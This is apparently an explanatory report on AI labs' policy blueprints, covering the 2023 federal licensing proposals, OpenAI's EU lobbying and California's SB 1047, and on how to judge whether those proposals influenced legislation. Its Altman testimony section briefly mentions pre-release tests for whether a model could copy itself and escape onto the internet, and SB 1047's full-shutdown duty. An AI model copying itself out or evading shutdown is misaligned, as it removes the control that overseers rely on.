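# AI labs' federal policy blueprints and what became of them in legislation

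## What a lab policy blueprint is and how its influence can be judged

A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the labs have repeatedly published proposals for how the United States should regulate them. Over the same years Congress argued about AI, two presidents issued executive orders on it, and several states wrote their own laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 survey from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, California, New York and Illinois had approved laws on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, by June 2026, but there was still no federal framework. It is harder to establish how much the labs' proposals influenced any of this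 than either the companies or their critics tend to suggest.

A policy blueprint is a document in which a lab sets out the laws or institutions it wants government to adopt. The lab chooses the subject and timing, writes for the public as well as for lawmakers, and usually describes a whole regulatory system. Labs also reach government in narrower ways. In testimony, a witness addresses a subject chosen by a congressional committee, giving short oral remarks at a hearing and submitting a longer written statement. In a comment to an agency, a lab answers the agency's questions, typically about a rule or plan the agency is preparing. In a letter on a bill, a lab takes a position on text someone else wrote and often asks for specific amendments. Draft bill text is statutory language that a member of Congress could introduce with little or no change.

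These categories overlap, since a company can attach a blueprint to its testimony or turn one into bill text a few weeks later. But a letter's influence is easier to check than a blueprint's, because the company usually identifies the clause it dislikes and anyone can see whether that clause changed. A blueprint often contains only general principles, and many different statutes could pass for the adoption of "independent evaluation".

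### The usual parts

Blueprints tend to have five parts: a statement of risk, a threshold for who is covered, a list of duties, an institution, and a position on state law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint has all five, but a provision-by-provision markup by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that OpenAI described the displacement of state law in far more detail than the testing methods and did not define "severe risk".

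A bill's definition of risk limits what the rest of the bill covers. US frontier bills generally concern catastrophic risk, which they define as more than 50 or 100 casualties, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS noted that European rules also cover violations of rights and environmental harm.

Most US bills set the threshold for which companies they cover in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, abbreviated as FLOP. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, a figure from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore be almost exactly at the threshold. Drafters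 like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough measure of danger, and many bills add a revenue or spending test to exclude small firms and universities. A company that meets the tests is a frontier developer.

There is a fair amount of agreement on developers' duties. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, commitments and proposals and found four obligations in every one: write a safety framework (a document on how the developer tests for severe risks and decides whether to release a model), publish it, assess each model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. Many also require reports of serious incidents. There is less agreement on the institution that would oversee developers. The usual federal candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Proposals differ on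 whether such a body should have blocking authority, the legal power to stop or reverse a release. Some would give part of the work to independent evaluators, outside organizations that test models or audit a developer's safety practices.

### From draft to law

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so every lab proposal needs a sponsor. The sponsor may first circulate the bill text for comment as a discussion draft, which has no formal standing. Once introduced, the bill gets a number and goes to a committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, updated in November 2025, describes the committee stage. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention. A hearing gathers views on a bill but doesn't change its text. Committee members can change the text at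 the markup, a meeting where they vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber.

In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control what reaches the floor. In the Senate, debate has no time limit by default, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without getting a final vote. The two chambers must then agree on identical text, either by trading amendments or by appointing a conference committee, a temporary panel from both chambers that negotiates one version. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If a bill doesn't complete these steps within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, it has to start over in a later one.

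A provision can also become law inside another bill even if its own bill fails, so anyone tracing a lab's provision has to search large legislative packages too. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) followed bills through three Congresses from 2017 on. Among Senate bills that got beyond committee, the share whose language ended up in another law rose from 7 to 18 percent, or from 36 bills to 102. A steady 28 percent of House-passed bills became law on their own, and the Senate took no action on more than half. In 2025, opponents of state AI laws tried and failed to attach a moratorium to must-pass legislation (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

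An executive order skips the whole sequence, since the president signs it and federal agencies carry it out. It has the force of law only where it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on authority from Congress. Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders* that a later president can generally revoke it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though its compute threshold remained in the state bills that had borrowed it. An order is also much weaker than a statute against state law. Trump signed one aimed at state AI laws in December 2025, but IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* pointed out that it neither invalidated those laws nor made them easier to challenge in court.

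### Preemption, floors and safe harbors

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying so in a statute, or by implication, for instance where a state rule obstructs the purpose of a federal one.

Small differences in the wording of a preemption clause can have large effects. Under the federal meat-inspection statute, states may not impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this phrase preempted California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). Such a clause makes the federal standard a ceiling. Congress can instead make it a floor, leaving states free to require more, by including a savings clause, which protects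 certain state laws from preemption. Under the federal statute on real-estate settlements, for example, a state law is not considered inconsistent merely because it gives consumers greater protection.

Two AI bills that both "preempt state AI laws" could leave an injured person with very different rights to sue because of small differences in wording. The Court normally reads a ban on state "requirements" to include the duties that people enforce through ordinary negligence suits, but it read "a law or regulation" in a boat-safety statute to allow those suits. A savings clause does not guarantee that a suit can proceed. In a 2000 case about car safety, the Court relied partly on such a clause to hold that Congress had not expressly barred a lawsuit, but then held that federal law barred it by implication.

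A safe harbor shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as following its own published safety framework. Some federal statutes instead contain what Adkins and colleagues call a compliance savings clause, under which a company that has obeyed the federal standard can still be liable under state law.

### A test of influence

A blueprint has to be judged one provision at a time. Congress might adopt its reporting duty, ignore its testing office and reject its preemption clause, and the company and its critics could then give different but accurate accounts of who won. The provisions should be specific enough that two readers would agree on whether a bill contains them, such as "publish a safety framework and update it every year" rather than "strong safety standards." Each provision is then scored by the furthest stage it reached, from never appearing in a bill to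 being signed into law.

That shows the outcome but not its cause. To judge the cause, a reader can check whether the idea was already in circulation before the lab proposed it, for example in a state law or an earlier bill. Evidence of influence includes text that matches in details two drafters would be unlikely to choose separately, or a lawmaker who credits the company. Silence from lawmakers is weak evidence against influence, since few of them advertise that a company wrote their bill. Judging influence also requires estimating what would probably have happened if the lab had published nothing. Nobody can know that with certainty, but successive versions of a bill and rival bills from the same months help.

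In an invented example, a lab called Northgate publishes a blueprint with four provisions in March. A representative introduces an AI bill in May, and a committee approves it in September. The bill gets no further, but Congress adds one of its sections to the annual defense bill, which the president signs in December.

| Northgate's provision | Furthest stage | Earlier circulation | Matching text or attribution | Probable result without Northgate |
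|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Committee approval | Two state laws | None | The same |
| Report serious incidents within 20 working days | Law, inside the defense bill | Rival bill with a 5-day limit | Same 20 days, same unusual exception; sponsor credits the company | A reporting duty with a shorter deadline |
| Create a federal testing office | Introduction; struck at markup | Think-tank proposal | None | The same |
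| Preempt state AI laws | No bill | Industry letters | None | The same |

Congress was going to require incident reports even without Northgate's plan, and Northgate gained fifteen working days and an exception. A news story announcing that the plan had become law would overstate Northgate's influence.

A company can therefore exert influence by supplying text that weakens a rule. A lab can also set the agenda by getting lawmakers to take up a problem or treat one solution as the default, even if the lawmakers write every word themselves. It can also delay a bill until the Congress ends, or block it outright. Yackee (2010), reviewing a large study of lobbying, particularly emphasized this power to stop unwanted change.

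Comparing the successive versions of a bill, which are public, can show where it was weakened. CSIS recorded, for instance, that a requirement to hire third-party evaluators was added to California's S.B. 53 in July 2025 but was not in the final text. The versions alone do not show who got it removed. It is even harder to establish that someone blocked or delayed a bill, because most bills fail without organized opposition.

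### The selection problem

Even a close match between a blueprint and a later law may be weak evidence of influence, because labs choose what to propose. A company with competent lobbyists has a fair idea of what legislators will accept. If it proposes only that, its proposals will tend to become law even if no one in Congress reads them.

The proposal and the law may also be similar because they share a source. CSIS found that the state bills closest to existing industry practice became law while the most burdensome ones failed, and described a "coevolution" of governments and companies. OpenAI based its June 2026 blueprint on state laws already passed or pending, so a federal bill that resembles the blueprint might have drawn on those state laws instead.

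Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds of influence after seeing a match = odds before × P(match, if the lab had influence) ÷ P(match, if it had none)

Suppose an observer starts with a 25 percent belief that a lab influenced a bill. The bill requires published safety frameworks, as the lab proposed. Several states already require them, so the chance of a match is high either way, perhaps 95 percent with influence and 80 percent without. The observer's belief should rise only to about 28 percent. Now suppose instead that the bill repeats an odd exception from the lab's document, which had a 50 percent chance of appearing with influence and a 2 percent chance without. Belief should rise from 25 percent to about 89 percent. The numbers are made up, but they show why unusual details deserve more attention than broad agreement.

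A lab might also ask for something it does not expect to get, as an opening bid or to improve its reputation, in which case the proposal's failure is poor evidence that the lab has little influence. Economists have long disagreed about why firms ask for regulation at all.

### How often anything passes

The share of all bills that become law is a starting point for estimating what would have happened without a blueprint. Members of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) introduced 19,316 bills, according to Rogers (2025), and 274 became law, according to Legis1, a publication that tracks Congress. That is 1.4 percent. This Congress enacted unusually few laws, but the rate would still have been only about 1.8 percent if it had enacted 355, the average for the previous five Congresses according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024).

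These figures understate a serious AI bill's chances of passing. Members introduce many bills just to make a point, a bill backed by a committee chair has much better odds, and the count misses language that Congress folds into other laws. The figures are still relevant to claims that a lab blocked a bill, since a bill that died after a lab opposed it would probably have died anyway.

The best evidence on lobbying itself comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008; published as a book in 2009), a study that political scientists designed to avoid famous cases. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying disclosures, giving more weight to the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently, even if it was dull. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, and the researchers followed each for four years.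 They used more than 300 interviews and a search of public documents to identify 2,221 advocates, whom they grouped into 214 "sides" according to the outcome they wanted on an issue.

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 17. After four years, it had not changed on 58, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. About 41 percent of the issues therefore saw some change within four years, and most of those changes were significant. That rate is far higher than the rate for bills, largely because organized groups were already working on the issues, agencies as well as Congress could act on them, and the issues did not expire after two years.

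A side's resources predicted its success poorly. The correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, partly because rich sides usually faced rich opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of those and won six. Challengers had the advantage on the other twelve, and policy changed on five.

The White House mattered much more. With other factors held at typical values, defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. Challengers had a 24 percent chance of winning some change, which fell to 6 percent when the administration opposed them. A lab's success in 2025 or 2026 therefore needs checking against the president's position before anyone credits the lab's lobbying.

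These findings should be applied to AI with some caution. Baumgartner and colleagues measured whether a side got what it wanted, not whether it caused the result, so the selection problem applies to their data as well. The disputes they studied also nearly always concerned existing programs, where earlier lobbying had already shaped the policy under attack, whereas in 2023 there was hardly any federal law on frontier models. A lab that wanted a federal statute was a challenger, with a challenger's poor odds, while a lab that wanted Congress to do nothing had the easier task. But once California and New York had passed their own laws, inaction by Congress left those laws in force, so a company that wanted them gone needed Congress to pass something.

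## The 2023 calls for federal licensing

In May 2023 no state had passed a law on frontier models, so the labs had nothing to ask Congress to preempt. They instead asked for unusually strict regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16 that the most powerful models should need a license, which a company would have to get from the government in advance and which the government could revoke. By July, Microsoft and a group of researchers, several of them lab employees, had published longer versions of the idea. Congress enacted none of these proposals, and two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring prior approval would be "disastrous."

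### The proposals

At the May hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He wanted safety standards with tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also wanted independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, to audit whether models met the standards.

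Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold for a license. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing used to train a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by capabilities, and offhand suggested two, manipulating a person's behavior or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents. Under his proposal, small companies, researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use and modify) would not need a license. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and not for the capabilities models had at the time.

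The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the labs, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under questioning, she conceded that some tools might need a license.

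Six days later, Altman and two other OpenAI founders extended the idea to international regulation. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems above a threshold, require audits and restrict their release. Companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The founders also suggested limiting how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. They wanted no licenses or audits for models below "a significant capability threshold", but Quartz noted that it was unclear which models would be exempt.

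Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, endorsed Altman's call the same month. Microsoft's *Governing AI* divided the industry into layers. Existing law would govern applications such as chatbots. Developers of "highly capable" models would need a license, which would require them to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, submit to testing by internal and external experts, and monitor the model after release. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold and later replacing it with one based on capabilities.

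Microsoft's blueprint also proposed a license for the data centers that test or run these models. Their operators would have to meet security standards and, for sensitive uses, verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Microsoft already ran such data centers, including one in Iowa built exclusively for OpenAI, but the blueprint said other companies could build their own and qualify.

### How a license would have worked

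*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, contained the fullest design. Seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and the rest came mostly from universities and research institutes. The first page carried a note that no author's organization necessarily endorsed the contents. The paper is therefore weaker evidence of what the labs wanted than Altman's testimony or Microsoft's blueprint.

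Most regulators punish a company after it breaks a rule. Anderljung and colleagues thought this could come too late for frontier models, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites.

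Under a deployment license, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it could be controlled, and would bring in outside experts to check. The results would determine what the developer could do next:

- If the tests found no severe risk, it could release the model without further restrictions under this regime.
- If the results were inconclusive, it could release the model but might have to monitor it closely for a period such as 12 months and keep the weights from high-risk parties.
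- If some uses were dangerous and others safe, it would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers.
- If it could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it could not release the model, and should consider deleting it.

The regulator would license a developer that showed it met the standards, and the developer would have to keep meeting them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter version of the assessment every three months or so, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

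They also considered requiring a development license before training began, because a thief can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without releasing it. The license might require strong security and a risk assessment before each training run. The closest precedents they found were the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the federal registration of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

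*Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 operations as an example of the threshold, an amount of computing it estimated would cost roughly $100 million or more. It argued that licensing was justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate, and that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also acknowledged that the methods for testing dangerous capabilities were immature. A regulator issuing licenses in 2023 would have had few agreed tests to rely on.

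### What Washington adopted

The first federal response was a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on July 21. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists eight nonbinding pledges, starting with internal and external security testing. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), described them as covering models more capable than GPT-4 and others already released.

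This looks like the first step OpenAI had suggested in May, that companies voluntarily follow the rules an agency would likely set, but the White House was already pressing for something similar. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other chief executives had visited the White House earlier that month, and Microsoft described its blueprint as partly a response to the White House's "recent call for commitments." The administration probably would have obtained similar pledges without the blueprints.

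Licensing got no further than a framework, a short outline with no legal text, released in September by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The version Blumenthal's office published begins by proposing a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. To get a license, a company would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture by the industry.

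There is some evidence that the May hearing put licensing at the top of that list. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal called for testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on dangerous uses and liability, but not for licenses. By the end of the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, senators including Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker had supported a federal AI agency. Altman was not the only source of the idea of licensing. Graham drew it from nuclear power plants and asked Altman to agree with him, Marcus proposed something at least as strict, and pollsters had asked Americans about FDA-style approval of AI as early as January 2022. Altman's main contribution was probably to make the idea look safe, since senators could now say that the industry's best-known executive wanted it.

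The senators' framework also departed from the labs' proposals in ways that would have cost the labs money. It had no compute threshold. It covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, as well as "sophisticated general-purpose" models, for which its example was GPT-4, a product already on sale. It would have let people sue AI companies for harms and denied them Section 230 protection, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hawley had circulated his own principles on "corporate guardrails" in June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), so these parts more likely came from the senators than from the labs.

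The framework's term "safety brakes" seems to have come from Microsoft, but the framework uses it for a different policy. Microsoft's blueprint had called for a way to shut down AI that runs power grids and other critical infrastructure if the AI misbehaved. The framework requires telling people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review. Smith told the subcommittee that the framework recognized the need for safety brakes, then described Microsoft's version.

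Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, came closest to making any of this binding. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, how they were protecting the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach the training threshold in about eleven and a half days.

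The order required companies to report test results to the government but gave the government no power to stop a release. A company could still sell a model that had failed every test, as long as it reported the failures.

The 10^26 threshold is the most specific match between the 2023 proposals and federal policy, because Anderljung and colleagues had used the same figure three months earlier. The match is only moderate evidence of influence, since drafters who wanted a round number somewhat above existing models had few choices. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the European Union later chose 10^25 as its threshold. If the chance of the same number was one in three without influence and 80 percent with it, an observer who initially thought influence was 25 percent likely would raise that to about 44 percent. Even if the paper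 did influence the threshold, the credit would go to a mixed group of academics and lab staff, and the paper's main recommendations went well beyond reporting.

| 2023 proposal | Furthest federal stage | Already in circulation | Probable result without the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| License from a new agency | Senate framework | FDA-style approval; nuclear licensing | Less prominent in the framework |
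| Required tests before release | Senate framework; the order required only reports of results | The labs' own testing | Much the same |
| Independent audits | Senate framework, with the oversight body as auditor; voluntary outside testing | Audits in finance and other industries | Much the same |
| Notice of large training runs | Binding under the order | Disclosure rules in other industries | Perhaps a different threshold |
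| Identity checks by data centers | A proposed rule for foreign customers | A January 2021 executive order on cloud computing | The same |
| International agency | None | The atomic energy agency | The same |

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. According to a note in the U.S. Code, President Trump revoked the order through a clause in Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

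### The objection from start-ups and open-source developers

Many people in the industry thought licensing would protect the companies asking for it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused some chief executives of seeking a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, said requiring a license to train models would be like requiring one to write code, and warned that it would concentrate power in a few companies.

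A license has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors, security staff and months of delay, which a large company can spread over far more revenue than a small one. OpenAI was also already doing much of the work a license would require. Altman told the senators that it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, with help from outside experts. A law requiring everyone to do the same would have added little to OpenAI's costs and a great deal to a new competitor's, an effect economists call "raising rivals' costs."

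The labs replied that small developers would never need a license. Altman said so to Ossoff, OpenAI repeated it in its post on superintelligence, and Microsoft wrote that it wanted to regulate only a "small number" of very advanced models. This was a good answer for a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one training run can afford a compliance department.

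But it depended on the threshold staying where it was, and Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that it would. Better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. They suggested lowering it over time by formula, which would have covered models trained with less and less compute. They also noted that someone could take an open model trained with just under the threshold amount and train it further. As one possible solution, they suggested minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of that amount.

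A hundredth of 10^26 operations is 10^24, which would cost about $1 million in computing at their prices. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released openly that July, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, just under 10^24. The next open model of that kind could have faced new rules despite being far smaller than anything the labs said they wanted to license.

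The Blumenthal–Hawley framework weakened the reply further by dropping the high threshold. Even if a lab proposes licensing only a few giant models, Congress can write a broader requirement.

None of this shows that the labs proposed licensing to hurt competitors. Anderljung and colleagues listed regulatory capture and centralization of power among the dangers, and recommended subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, though a chief executive can want a company to succeed for other reasons. The objection is strong whatever the labs' motives, because licensing would have the same effect on competition even if they were sincere.

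### Why no licensing law followed

The licensing proposal had not been written as a bill. None of the labs' documents contained statutory text, and the senators' framework left the hardest questions open. Blumenthal told the September hearing that "there will be regulation" and that the only question was "how soon and what," according to a statement his office published. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. In September 2024, the entry for the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) in the policy database AGORA still contained the same outline, marked as proposed and not enacted.

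The calls for licensing left difficult details unsettled. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the key elements of a license still needed defining. Hirono had said in May that she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. The choice between a new agency and existing ones also remained open. IBM opposed a new agency, so senators couldn't treat the industry as united in support of it.

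The framework also lacked the support of the Senate leaders who control the chamber's schedule. Blumenthal and Hawley led only one subcommittee. Their September hearing took place the day before the first of the AI forums that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was running separately, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Schumer's process ended in May 2024 with a policy roadmap that called for more research money and did not propose a licensing agency. When the White House announced the voluntary commitments, it promised an executive order and "bipartisan legislation", according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, but it did not push for licensing. That probably mattered more than anything the labs did, since the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues found that the administration's position strongly predicted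 policy change.

Smith endorsed the framework's licensing regime at the September hearing, so at least one very large company publicly supported licensing even after the senators had made the idea broader and more expensive. The failure of licensing therefore shouldn't be blamed on the labs. A company's public request carries little weight in Congress. Senator Chris Coons had made this point in May about privacy law, which Congress had failed to pass "even though industry has been asking us to regulate data privacy."

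Alternatively, the labs may never have pushed very hard. Endorsing a bill that is unlikely to pass carries little risk and improves a company's reputation. This could be tested by comparing what the companies told senators in public with what they asked for in private. For OpenAI, a document from Brussels allows a partial comparison.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties, including testing, documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft. Billy Perrigo obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and described it in his June 2023 *Time* article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

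OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It objected to an amendment that would have classified AI systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work, arguing that a separate duty to label such content was enough. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without a new assessment each time.

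OpenAI had asked that general-purpose models not be treated as inherently high-risk, and the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way. It created a separate category for "foundation models," with a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept a separate regime for general-purpose models and added stricter duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

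The evidence that OpenAI caused this is weaker. The paper shows what the company asked for and when, and the later text matches it on several points, but no published document shows an official adopting OpenAI's wording or crediting its arguments. Google and Microsoft were lobbying for much the same thing. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had also classified systems by use rather than general capability, so OpenAI was partly defending the existing design against an amendment. The EU might well have reached the same result without OpenAI's paper.

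The position Perrigo reported OpenAI taking in Brussels is fairly consistent with Altman's testimony, although his report is often cited as proof that the testimony was insincere. In Brussels OpenAI opposed heavy duties on the models it was already selling, and in Washington it supported heavy duties on more powerful models that did not exist yet. Someone who believed that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its successors would be dangerous could honestly hold both views, but so could a company that wanted to look responsible without taking on immediate obligations. The two positions would conflict once OpenAI's own products approached the kind of model Altman had said should need a license.

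### Altman's reversal in 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on May 8, 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race with China. Fortune (2025) described the testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. He now asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." When the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, Altman replied that it would be disastrous.

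In 2023, Altman had wanted prior approval, under which developers would have to get a license and their models would have to pass specific tests before release. Cruz's question was loaded, and a person could reject a European-style process while still supporting a license for a handful of very large models, but Altman's short answer did not make that distinction.

The evidence that OpenAI's models could be dangerous had grown since 2023, which counts against the charitable explanation that OpenAI had learned they were less dangerous than it feared. In its *Deep research System Card* of February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Altman had told Ossoff that help with novel biological agents was one of two capabilities that should trigger a license.

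Competition with China is the reason Altman himself emphasized, and it had become more pressing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, apparently at a much lower cost. After that, waiting several months for government approval looked like a greater disadvantage. But senators had also raised China at the 2023 hearing, and Altman's answer then was to seek worldwide standards. The rivalry better explains why he might want a faster or narrower license than why he would drop the idea.

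The likely effect of licensing on OpenAI had also changed. In 2023, every model on the market was below 10^26 operations, so a license at that threshold would have restricted nobody for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the first models had passed it by early 2025, and OpenAI's next models would likely have needed approval under such a law. The timing is what one would expect if OpenAI's support for licensing had depended on not being restricted by it.

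Politics explains the change in Altman's testimony at least as well as commercial interest does. In 2023 he was speaking to a Democratic chairman who wanted regulation, under a president who was preparing an executive order. In 2025 he faced a Republican chairman who opposed regulation, under a president who had revoked that order on his first day. Both times he told the committee roughly what its chairman wanted to hear. His testimony alone can't separate the two explanations, since the politics and the commercial costs changed at about the same time. OpenAI's return to mandatory testing in June 2026 is slight evidence against the commercial explanation, because its models were larger by then and testing should have cost more.

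## California's SB 1047 and the labs' letters, 2024

By the summer of 2024 Congress had mostly given up on regulating AI until after the November elections, according to Fortune (2024). California's legislature was still considering Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February. The bill would have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophes and let the state sue those that didn't. This time the labs were responding to statutory text. Anthropic asked for fifteen specific changes and got many of them, while OpenAI asked California to leave the subject to Congress. Both chambers passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

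### The bill before the August amendments

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed the bill for a hearing on June 18. The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. As with the 2023 licensing proposals, no model on the market was yet large enough to be covered.

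Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from model conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable severity.

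The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model's training and operation. Open-source developers had worried that they would have to be able to shut down copies that other people had already downloaded. The committee's amendments limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028, they would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before each release. The committee insisted that this was not "a state-sponsored licensing regime", and no official would have approved releases. But auditors accredited by a state agency would have had much of the power that in 2023 Altman wanted to give a federal agency. The final bill kept annual audits but dropped the certificate.

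The new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, accredited auditors, written guidance, charged fees and, from 2027, adjusted the compute threshold. The state attorney general could have sued violators for up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, not counting labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Courts could have awarded damages or ordered a developer to delete a model only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties required neither, so the state could have sought them over an inadequate protocol even if the model had hurt nobody. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and objected to it more than to anything else in the bill.

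Several smaller duties also mattered in the negotiations. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, let employees take concerns to the state, and publish uniform prices. Operators of large data centers would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, much as Microsoft had proposed in its 2023 blueprint.

### Anthropic's fifteen requests

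On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was to consider the bill next. Anthropic would not support the bill as written, but committed to supporting it if the committee made all the changes the company proposed.

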